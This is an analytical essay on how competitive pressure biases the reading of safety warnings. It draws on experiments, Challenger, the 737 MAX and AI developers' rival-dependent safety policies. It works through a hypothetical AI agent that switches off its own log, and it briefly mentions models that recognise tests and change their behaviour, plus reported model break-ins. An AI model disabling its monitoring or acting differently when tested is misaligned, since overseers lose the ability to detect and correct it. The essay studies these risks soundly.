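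Copying an Unsafe opponent could also be sensible. A player who chose Safe in the first round and then copied an opponent who always chose Unsafe would finish half a step behind and face no setback. A developer in second place would have no such protection from a catastrophic AI accident. Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population of players using four simple strategies, and at the 90% maximum, starting Safe and then copying did best. They built the simulation around behaviour they had already observed, so it helps explain the results but doesn't independently confirm them.

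### What the experiment leaves untested

Fernández Domingos and Han varied the size of the risk but not the competition. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much rivalry itself changes people's choices. They also acknowledge that their analysis does not establish that one player's move caused the other's. The participants were playing a short online game for a £2 prize, so they had far less at stake than a company trying to survive.

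The experiment's main limitation as evidence about warnings is that participants had nothing to interpret. The screen showed each player their own risk in every round, and a setback affected only that player. Halden's executive, by contrast, must infer the danger from ambiguous records, and her customers may bear the loss. A participant who saw a 40% risk and chose Unsafe was accepting that risk for a chance at the prize. The study therefore tells us far more about why people override warnings than about why they discount them.

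*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, had language models play the game in groups of two to five. The models could often recall the rules but still lost track of the race or miscalculated the expected payoffs, and describing the same game in a different but equivalent way could change their choices. Behaviour also differed widely between models. Language models would be cheap participants for further experiments, but these results give little reason to treat them as stand-ins for executives.

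An experiment on discounting would have to make the danger uncertain and measure participants' beliefs as well as their choices. For example, each participant could run a project with a 20% chance of a hidden fault, using a test that flags 80% of faulty projects and 20% of sound ones. By Bayes' rule, the correct probability of a fault after a flag is 50%. Participants would see their test result, estimate the chance of a fault and then decide whether to continue.

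The researchers would randomly give half the participants a rival. A computer should play the rival according to rules announced in advance, and faults in the two projects should occur independently. Otherwise participants could reasonably treat the rival's decision to continue as evidence that their own project was safe. Both groups would see the same evidence about their own projects. If both put the chance of a fault at 50% but the group with rivals continues more often, rivalry has led participants to override the warning. If the group with rivals puts the chance at 35% and the other group puts it at 50%, rivalry has led participants to discount the warning.

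Many people are bad at this kind of arithmetic, so both groups might miss 50% by a wide margin. The important result is the difference between the groups' estimates, and whether it appears only after bad news. If people with rivals also reacted less to clean results, they might just be distracted. Paying people for accurate estimates would discourage them from making up a number to justify what they already wanted to do, but it might also suppress the bias that the experiment is meant to detect. The researchers could pay half of each group for accuracy and compare their estimates with those of the other half.

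Real warnings rarely come with known error rates, so they are easier to interpret charitably than a test with stated percentages. A second version of the experiment could replace the test with a written incident report, such as Halden's eleven records of an agent switching off its own log, and ask participants how likely it is that the cause was harmless. There would be no correct answer to compare with, but if participants randomly assigned a rival found the harmless explanation more likely than those without one, the difference would be due to the rival.

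## How competitive pressure changes the reading of evidence

Halden's executive could accept that her agent may be dangerous and release it anyway, but her decision would be easier if she believed it was safe. A rival gives her another reason to want the harmless explanation to be true. That wish can bias how she and her staff read the evidence. Her company's rules, records and choice of reviewers can also bias the reading, even when everyone reasons carefully.

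### Reasoning towards a wanted conclusion

Psychologists call the direct effect motivated reasoning. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguished people who want an accurate answer from people who want a particular one. She proposed that the second group search their memories for facts and rules that support the answer they want, and accept it only if they can build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. Someone who wants to believe she will do well at university may recall more of her past successes than her failures. She feels objective because she doesn't notice that a different wish would have brought different memories to mind.

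If Kunda is right, the evidence limits how far people can fool themselves. Halden's engineer could hardly explain away a record in which the agent wrote out a plan to sabotage the company. Eleven records of disabled logging are much easier to explain away, because saving disk space is a good reason to switch off a log. Motivated reasoning should therefore do the most damage when warnings are ambiguous, as most warnings of misalignment are.

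A later experiment in *Motivated Skepticism* (Ditto and Lopez, 1992) shows one way this happens. Students dipped a strip of paper in their saliva, believing it tested for an enzyme. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Students who thought no change meant bad news about their health took longer to accept the result, and were more likely to repeat the test, than those who thought it meant good news.

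Halden could do the same with its safety tests. Suppose a test flags 80% of dangerous agents each time it runs. If the engineers rerun every failure up to twice and accept the first pass, a dangerous agent is caught only if it fails three times in a row. Each rerun looks like extra care, but if the runs are independent, this policy reduces the share of dangerous agents caught from 80% to 51%.

Critics in the 1970s objected that the results of studies on motivated reasoning could be explained without motives. People might reach flattering conclusions because those conclusions fitted what they already believed. Kunda accepted that both explanations could fit almost any single study, and tried to answer the objection by describing how motives affect memory and the choice of reasoning strategies. The objection still matters when outsiders judge a developer. An engineer who has watched an agent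 behave well for a year has an honest reason to expect a warning sign to have a harmless cause, so her charitable reading doesn't by itself show that competition has biased her.

Kunda also reviewed experiments in which people showed less bias when they expected to justify their judgements to others. In some, the effect appeared only if people knew about the requirement before they saw the evidence, so telling Halden's engineer that she must defend her reading may not help if she has already seen the results. In other experiments, biases were stronger under time pressure, so a launch date three weeks away could distort her judgement even if she had no preferred answer.

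### How small errors change the decision

Halden's engineer gave the disabled logging a likelihood ratio of 1.5 instead of four, and so arrived at a probability of 7% instead of 17%. If Halden's stopping threshold is 10%, as it was when the rival had an even chance of causing the same harm, that misreading alone leads Halden to release the model instead of pausing.

A small change in one assumption can produce this error. The ratio of four came from assuming that 40% of dangerous agents and 10% of harmless ones switch off their logs. If the engineer instead assumes that 27% of harmless agents do so, the ratio drops to 1.5. Any figure above about 19% brings the estimated probability of danger below the threshold. Nobody at Halden has counted how many harmless agents switch off their logs, so 10% and 20% would look equally reasonable in a memo.

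The error grows with repeated warnings if the engineer judges each one separately. Suppose she starts with a 5% probability that the agent is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 19, and then sees three independent warnings, each four times as likely if the agent is dangerous as if it is not. Together, the warnings multiply the odds by 64, which raises the probability to 77%. If she instead explains each warning away and starts again from 5% when the next one arrives, she never gets above 17%, however many warnings she sees.

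| Warnings so far | Full weight, all remembered | Weight cut to 1.5, all remembered | Full weight, each then forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 7% | 17% |
| 2 | 46% | 11% | 17% |
| 3 | 77% | 15% | 17% |

If a rival will very probably cause the same harm anyway, the threshold for pausing rises to 50%, so Halden should pause at 77% but not at 17%. Earlier incidents can also drop out of the assessment even if nobody has a bad memory, because three teams could each investigate one incident, find a plausible harmless cause and close it without hearing about the other two.

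The 77% figure is correct only if the warnings are independent, meaning that one warning doesn't make another more likely among harmless agents, or among dangerous ones. If a single broken monitor produced all three, the second and third add almost no evidence and the probability stays near 17%. If the warnings are partly dependent, the ratio for each new warning must take the earlier ones into account. For example, if the second warning is only twice as likely from a dangerous agent as from a harmless one, given the first, and the third only 1.5 times as likely, given the first two, the probability reaches 39%.

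A second warning can also make the first more serious. Suppose the engineer blamed the first incident on a full disk, and the agent then switches off its log on a server with plenty of space. She now has less reason to believe her first explanation. Three warnings are usually much more worrying when each needs a different innocent explanation than when one explanation covers all three.

### Rules and routines with the same effect

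If the probability that the agent is dangerous is 17%, Halden's safety engineers cannot show with 95% confidence that it is dangerous, and the product team cannot show with 95% confidence that it is safe. Whether Halden releases the agent therefore depends on which team has the burden of proof. If the probability of danger started at 5%, the engineers would need evidence 361 times as likely in a dangerous agent as in a harmless one to meet their burden. Competition can shift the burden onto them by making release the default and requiring a justification for delay. Company safety rules can add to the burden if they attach heavy consequences to declaring a danger.

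A burden of proof is a rule for making decisions, so adopting a bad one isn't strictly a misreading of the evidence. People misread the evidence when they treat a failure to prove that a system is dangerous as a finding that it is safe.

People also get used to anomalies. If the agent switches off its log and nothing bad follows, the next occurrence looks less alarming. A harmless episode is often only weak evidence of safety. Suppose a dangerous agent would cause visible harm in one such episode out of ten. One harmless episode should lower the engineer's estimate from 17% to about 16%, and she would need 14 to return to 5%. If a dangerous agent would wait for a better opportunity, she learns nothing from the harmless episodes.

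How a problem is labeled determines who handles it and which other problems it is counted with. If Halden files the incident as a logging defect, the logging team will repair the log, and the tally of possible signs of misalignment will stay at zero. That label may be correct. Anthropic first applied a similar label to its models' break-ins, describing them as closer to an operational failure, and revised it only because it kept testing.

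The choice of who judges the evidence can also bias the conclusion. A manager whose bonus depends on the launch date has a motive to find the harmless explanation convincing. Even without a bonus, she may hear every day how a delay would hurt the company and see the safety evidence only in a one-page summary.

### The O-rings on Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, where rubber O-rings should have formed a seal. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center oversaw them. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* documents the decisions that led to the accident in enough detail that we can look for each of these mechanisms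 in them.

The engineers who designed the joint did not expect hot gas to touch the O-rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded one of them by 0.053 inches. The Rogers Commission found that as the damage recurred, NASA and Thiokol increased the amount they considered acceptable. In 1984 they relied on a calculation that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches and a test in which a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. On a flight in April 1985, an O-ring in another type of joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for six flights in a row.

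The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared this to Russian roulette, because each safe flight made the next one seem less risky. Challenger's last mission followed 24 successful shuttle flights. If each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would still be a 38% chance of 24 successes in a row, so the record was poor evidence that the risk was low.

The way the problem was recorded also hid it. The shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, testified that the booster project had not classed the erosion as an anomaly and so had not logged it in the system that should have alerted him to it. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem, although the problem had no permanent repair. When the commission asked the engineer Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, Marshall's records listed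 the problem as closed. Mulloy called that entry an error, but because of it the problem did not come up as an open constraint in the final review.

The best evidence about cold weather was already in NASA's files. The managers had compared temperatures only for flights on which O-rings were damaged. Those temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The undamaged flights changed the picture:

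| O-ring temperature | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence for a temperature effect, because the commission could see the results when it chose where to divide the flights. The forecast for the Challenger launch was about 26°F. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had compared damage on cold and warm flights, so their failure to examine the evidence properly came before any misjudgment of it.

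### The night before the launch

On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by telephone not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Roger Boisjoly, one of them, explained that cold rubber might seal too slowly. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the leak on the coldest flight had been much worse, but he couldn't quantify his concern when asked.

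George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said the recommendation appalled him, though he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then said the data were inconclusive and recommended launching.

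Lund and Boisjoly both testified that the burden of proof had been reversed. Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that night its engineers felt they had to prove that the boosters would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," Lund said. Nobody could have proved it, since, as Feynman noted, five of the joints held even on the flight that killed the crew. The engineers' inability to prove failure was not evidence that the boosters were safe at 26°F.

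The people who decided against the warning also didn't pass it on. Late that night Mulloy called Aldrich to say that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas, but he didn't mention the argument about the O-rings. He testified that he considered it an issue for his own level of management, and that it had been resolved. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known about the argument.

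### Did the managers knowingly gamble?

In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) describes finding in the archives that several supposed rule violations had followed NASA's rules. This led her to give up the simplest explanation, which she had expected to confirm, that managers under schedule pressure understood the danger and took a chance. That would be a case of overriding. One of the supposed violations, waiving a launch constraint, meant carrying out an extra review and signing a record of it. The words "acceptable risk", which had shocked Feynman, also appeared in assessments of other shuttle parts, because NASA formally accepted some remaining risk in every experimental vehicle.

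Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. After each flight with damage, engineers treated the damage as a possible danger, analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable. After the next successful flight, that conclusion became a precedent. The warnings looked weaker at the time than they do now, because undamaged flights came between the damaged ones and some of the damage had causes that seemed unlikely to recur. The engineers who opposed the last launch had produced the earlier analyses. By this account, NASA discounted the warnings collectively over several years, and few people had to be dishonest or reckless.

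The testimony mostly supports Vaughan. Mulloy argued about facts, including tests in which O-rings sealed at 30°F, and did not argue that the schedule justified a serious risk of failure. Vaughan also found that 15 working engineers took part in the teleconference, but the commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch. This made the split between cautious engineers and reckless managers look clearer than it was.

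Her account fits the final night less well. She sees it as a repeat of the earlier decisions, but Lund and Boisjoly described a reversal of the normal burden of proof. Boisjoly, who read her manuscript, complained, "You make us sound like puppets." He had seen the danger and said so, which is hard to explain if the culture had kept everyone from seeing it. Most plausibly, years of discounting made the engineers' warning seem weak, and it then failed to meet the reversed burden of proof.

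The slow repair of the joint looks more like overriding warnings than discounting them. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) rejected poor communication as the main cause, because all levels of shuttle management had received information about the joint. The committee blamed years of bad technical decisions and found that NASA and Thiokol had put schedules and costs ahead of safety when they could have redesigned the joint. But it also said that managers had failed to understand or fully accept how serious the problem was, so discounting and overriding probably reinforced each other.

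### How much of this was competition?

Challenger is better evidence about pressure in general than about racing, because NASA had no rival about to launch its own shuttle. Some of the pressure did come from competition, though. The House committee blamed Congress, the administration and NASA itself for pushing the agency towards frequent flights at internationally competitive prices. NASA flew nine missions in 1985, scheduled 15 for 1986 and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990. The Rogers Commission thought that commitments to customers may sometimes have obscured engineering concerns. It also concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer.

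However, in its recommendation on flight rates, reprinted in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, the commission blamed the country's reliance on the shuttle as its main launch vehicle for "relentless pressure". A second launch system might have eased that pressure by giving customers an alternative.

Schedule pressure did not defeat every warning. Vaughan notes that NASA had already delayed Challenger three times, and that the engineers who opposed its launch had previously obtained a two-month delay for another problem. High crosswinds had stopped the launch on the day of the teleconference. There was a recognised limit for wind but none for joint temperature, so the engineers had to argue for one at the last minute.

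### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX involved a more direct commercial rivalry. Boeing launched it in 2011 to compete with Airbus's more fuel-efficient A320neo. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated it was pointing too high. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

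In its 2020 final report on the Boeing 737 MAX, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that competition with Airbus had put Boeing under great pressure to cut costs and keep to its schedule. It also found that some employees had recognised the danger years earlier. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation of MCAS, a flight-control system, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing designed the system assuming that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2015 an engineer asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set the system off, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design.

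Boeing's response to these warnings is consistent with discounting, since it kept an optimistic assumption about pilots after its own test had cast doubt on it. But Boeing also did not give the 2012 result to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* (2026) goes further and says that pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial. Someone who hides a problem may understand it very well, so concealment is poor evidence that rivalry distorted anyone's beliefs.

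The FAA's response to the first crash looks more like overriding a warning. Its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

### When competition makes warnings harder to ignore

Competition can also push a company towards taking a warning seriously. In July 1985 Boisjoly wrote that NASA might give Thiokol's contract to a competitor if the company did not solve the O-ring problem soon. The following month Thiokol announced a task force on the seals, although its members soon complained that management wasn't supporting it.

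Rivals can also expose each other's faults. Anthropic began searching its own records only after OpenAI had disclosed an incident. A competitor would want to find faults in Halden's agent as much as Halden's managers wanted to find none, and it might notice an excuse that everyone inside the company had accepted. It could also exaggerate, so its accusation would need the same scrutiny as Halden's reassurance.

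This works best when outsiders can see the fault. The two 737 MAX crashes were public, and the grounding that followed cost Boeing billions of dollars. Before the crashes, airlines and Airbus had no access to the 2012 simulator result, just as Halden's rival has no access to Halden's two million records.

The threat of losing customers after a disaster deters an executive only as much as she expects a disaster. If she has talked herself into lowering her estimate of the risk from 17% to 7%, the penalty she expects also shrinks by more than half. Competition may therefore discourage her from overriding a warning she takes seriously, but do much less if she has already discounted it.

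### How far the comparison with AI goes

Challenger and the 737 MAX are famous because they ended in disaster, so they can't show how often organisations dismiss similar warnings and turn out to be right. NASA had placed more than 700 shuttle parts in the same category of seriousness as the booster joints, and most never caused an accident. The two cases show that these mechanisms can affect capable people who know that lives are at stake, but not that they are affecting any particular AI company.

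AI developers face a harder problem than the shuttle engineers did in some respects. The engineers could measure O-ring erosion in thousandths of an inch and test rubber in the cold. Nobody has a comparable measure of misalignment, which leaves more room for the plausible justifications Kunda described. Unlike O-rings, AI models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour, so a long run of good results may be even weaker evidence than 24 safe shuttle flights. Warnings about the O-rings accumulated over nearly a decade, but an AI developer may have only months between the first sign of a problem and an incident such as the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026.

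AI developers have one large advantage over NASA, which could not refly its coldest mission on a warm day to see whether the leak disappeared. A developer can often restart a model from the same point with one detail changed, as Anthropic did to test whether its model had really believed that its target was simulated. If Halden's engineer thinks her agent switched off the log to save disk space, she can rerun it with an empty disk and see whether it still switches off the log.

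## Company safety rules that depend on what rivals do

A company can guard against motivated reasoning by deciding in advance what it will treat as dangerous and how it will respond. Halden could have promised a year ago not to release any agent that switches off its own log until engineers had found the cause. Its executive would have had much less to decide three weeks before the launch. But keeping such a promise puts a company at a disadvantage when a rival has made no similar one, so some AI developers make competitor-conditional commitments. These are safety promises that apply only if rivals take similar precautions or the company has a clear lead.

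Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented example. Anthropic has published every version since 2023, and the person who led the latest rewrite has explained at length why he thought the earlier promises were distorting the company's judgement of danger.

### From a general promise to a conditional one

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, call it the first framework of its kind from an AI company and count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. The first version consisted mainly of if-then rules. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place, which it called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Anthropic committed that if its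 models became too capable for its safeguards, it would pause training or delay release until the safeguards caught up.

The 2023 policy had one exception involving other developers. Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency" if AI would help to stop it. One such emergency would be a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards would not have qualified.

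In October 2024 Anthropic made the exception much wider, so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical review by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), describes the reasoning that if a rival was already imposing a serious risk on the world, the extra risk from Anthropic would be small. In exchange, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including the danger from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. In Halden's decision, the exception applies when r is high. Williams and Freund point out that the clause made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. But Anthropic had put the clause in a footnote, and many people still believed that the promise to pause was binding.

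Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) removed the implied promise. In it, the company argued that society should care about the total risk from all developers. It said that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive who had told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

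The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises on its own to keep its existing safeguards. But it now only recommends that the industry adopt security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, and it will not commit to doing so alone.

Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could weaken them if rivals didn't match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them only if rivals do the same or it has a clear lead. The two rules might often lead to the same safeguards if all developers knew exactly what the others were doing. But when it's unclear what rivals are doing, the old rule keeps the stronger safeguards in place, while the new one keeps the weaker ones.

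### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic's current rules about rivals are in Appendix A of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. The strictest of them apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic would consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also consider it crossed if it saw, or expected, AI capabilities improving at double the rate it would expect without AI's help. For this second test, automation would have to be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, and the trend would have to look likely to accelerate further.

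| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor at or near this level can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and to delay until it does |
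| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| None of these applies | No specific promise to delay |

Anthropic says that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, to make its models safer. It added words to this effect in April 2026, after readers asked for clarification. It maintains that it was already free to pause, which is true of any company, with or without a policy.

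Suppose Halden had adopted the same rules, its agent counted as highly capable, and a rival was about to launch a similar agent. Halden would then have no clear lead. If the rival's safeguards were weak, or Halden couldn't tell how strong they were, Halden would have no duty to match them either. The appendix would not require a delay, whether the chance that the agent was dangerous was 17% or 70%. This gap arises in close races between companies that know little about each other's precautions.

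The word "every" also makes the promise to match rivals easy to escape, because one careless or secretive developer is enough to release Halden from it. If Halden has four close competitors and is 90% confident in the safety measures of each, it can be only 66% confident in all four, assuming its doubts about them are independent. That is hardly strong evidence.

A company that does lead can delay only as long as its lead lasts. If Halden were four months ahead and stopped work completely, its promise to delay would expire within four months, even if its engineers were still looking for the fault.

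Anthropic has procedures for going ahead in the remaining cases. If it judges that the industry's AI systems pose a high risk, and justifies continuing partly by arguing that it adds only a small share of that risk, it must publish what it knows about its competitors and how that affected its assessment. It must also explain the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with power over the choice of directors, must approve the report. Under such a rule, Halden's executive would have to publish the 17%, along with her reasons for thinking that the rival would cause the same harm anyway.

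### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic noted when it announced version 3.0 of its policy that both companies had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first version. Both have also written clauses about rivals. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer produces a comparably dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

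Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 said that some precautions lose much of their value unless the whole industry takes them, and that the company's own use of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

OpenAI's clause resembles Anthropic's 2024 exception, since both companies would start with full safeguards and relax them only in response to a rival. OpenAI promises to remain more careful than that rival, but the least careful developer then determines how far OpenAI's safeguards can fall. Google DeepMind's clause is closer to Anthropic's position since 2026, in which the strongest measures are mainly recommendations for all developers. At all three companies, executives can relax or withhold a precaution because of what they believe about another developer's AI, which they know less about than their own.

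### When declaring a danger means having to stop

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023 with the evaluation organisation METR. He later joined Anthropic, where he led the work on version 3.0 of its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argues that the old promise to pause made it harder for Anthropic to assess risk honestly.

Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well cross the next major thresholds within two years. The old policy would then have called for protection against theft by state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the company's work almost as severely. Declaring a threshold crossed could therefore do Anthropic great damage, and he expected little public benefit from it. He says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models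 lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls.

A manager's decision to declare an agent dangerous can depend on what the declaration would lead to. Suppose Halden would lose 10 units by failing to declare a dangerous agent, and that declaring it would avoid that loss. If a declaration leads only to extra monitoring, at a loss of 1 unit, a manager who only wants to minimise expected losses will make it whenever the probability of danger is above 10%. If it leads to a year's pause, at a loss of 8 units, she will make it only above 80%. If the evidence puts the probability at 17%, she will declare the danger in the first case and keep quiet in the second.

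It is reasonable to require a higher probability of danger before taking a step with greater downsides. But under the old policy, declaring a threshold crossed was both a finding about the model and a decision to stop. Someone who thought a pause would be a mistake had to dispute the finding, unless the company was willing to use its exception publicly. The downsides of pausing, which should affect only the decision, could therefore influence the estimate of the danger.

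Karnofsky was in a good position to notice the pressure, but he also wanted the policy changed and so had reason to emphasise its faults. His testimony doesn't establish that anyone at Anthropic concealed a danger or discounted a warning.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. Despite its finding, Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety policy abolished the threshold. This sequence fits Karnofsky's view that the old thresholds had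 become hard to apply. It also fits a suspicion that the company changed a rule that was about to constrain it, although he writes that he had been pushing for the change for about a year.

### The example of ASL-3

Anthropic's experience with its ASL-3 safeguards illustrates the problem, although they address misuse rather than misalignment. They include controls that make the model harder to steal and filters that block dangerous requests about weapons. Anthropic's policy at the time let it release a model with weaker safeguards only if the model was far enough below the relevant threshold. By May 2025 the company felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, so it activated ASL-3.

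More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not show that a novice could make a weapon with a model's help. The company supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

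Karnofsky now expects developers to spend a long time in a "grey zone" between these two findings, where they can't show that a model is safe or convince anyone else that it is dangerous. He had once imagined that companies would cross a single recognisable line, early enough to prevent serious harm but late enough that governments would respond to the alarm.

When in doubt about ASL-3, Anthropic chose caution, and it says it could do so without an unreasonable burden. If the same evidence had required it to stop training new models, it would have had much more reason to keep arguing that the threshold was still some way off. This comparison supports Karnofsky's argument, but he also credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to misuse than they would otherwise have been, because the safeguards were a public goal and a condition of moving forward. A trigger can therefore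 distort a company's assessment of its models and still lead to useful safety work. Karnofsky responds that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable, as ASL-3 turned out to be and the higher levels, in his view, were not.

### Was it a broken promise?

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to accept it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise and pause, falling behind its rivals. It could keep the promise on paper and then use the exception, which would give it a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even if it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third option because they think candour is better than a commitment the company would not honour.

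They still list serious drawbacks. A company that broke a promise not to release a dangerous model would face public outrage and perhaps regulatory action. They expect a much weaker reaction to a report in which the company admits unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead. Other developers may treat the change as permission to weaken their own promises. Anthropic also still sets most of its own goals and judges its own progress.

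Other critics say that Anthropic broke its word. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in the comments on Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to abandon it. If the commitment had always depended on other companies, he argued, Anthropic could have written that plainly into the policy. Another commenter said that people had made career decisions based on the promise.

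Mowshowitz reprints an early exchange about the policy, in which someone complained that it didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read the policy. After the policy changed, Hubinger said he had meant only that the text clearly stated where the lines were, not that they would never move. Habryka answered that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected major revisions and had discussed escape clauses in his earlier writing. He accepted that the complaints about reliance were probably partly true, but said he had seen few specifics.

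These exchanges suggest that the critics are right about the impression Anthropic gave, and Karnofsky himself holds the company responsible for it. But Habryka also thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, and Mowshowitz says that essentially nobody wants Anthropic to pause merely because it once said it would. They disagree with Karnofsky mostly about what the company owes people who believed it and how far to trust its remaining promises. Mowshowitz thinks those promises deserve very little trust. He praises Anthropic for admitting the change in advance, but expects "you should see one of the other guys" to become a universal excuse for going ahead.

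If Anthropic's promises count for less, its record becomes more important. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that Nathan Calvin included version 3.0 in a list of complaints about the company in October 2026. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made, such as delaying a model called Mythos and filtering requests about biology very strictly. Those choices are some evidence of what Anthropic will do when it is free to decide, but they don't show what it would do if it had to sacrifice its position in the race.

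### Does dropping the trigger remove the bias?

If a finding of danger no longer forces a company to pause, its staff have one less reason to avoid the finding. They still have others, because a company that calls its own model dangerous may lose customers and investors or attract regulators. Anthropic's rules can also require extra disclosures and the board's approval after a finding of high risk across the industry. Those requirements are much milder than a pause, so the incentive to describe a high risk as moderate should be weaker.

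When a company's safety rules depend on what rivals do, bias can make it too pessimistic about rivals' models as well as too optimistic about its own. Williams and Freund objected to keeping the old exception because it would tempt Anthropic to understate its own share of the risk, and the same objection applies to the procedure in version 3.4. Halden's executive could report the 17% honestly but set r at 0.9 instead of 0.5. Similarly, a company that is delaying because it has a lead can end the delay by deciding that its rivals have caught up.

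Karnofsky concedes that flexible policies leave more room for motivated reasoning, but he thinks rigid ones are riskier, because nobody can predict the future of AI well enough to write good rules years in advance, and a bad rule can commit a company to the wrong action. His case is strongest where the old rule demanded something nearly impossible, and weaker for a trigger that would require a month's delay and an investigation. Halden could survive that, and it might settle the question.

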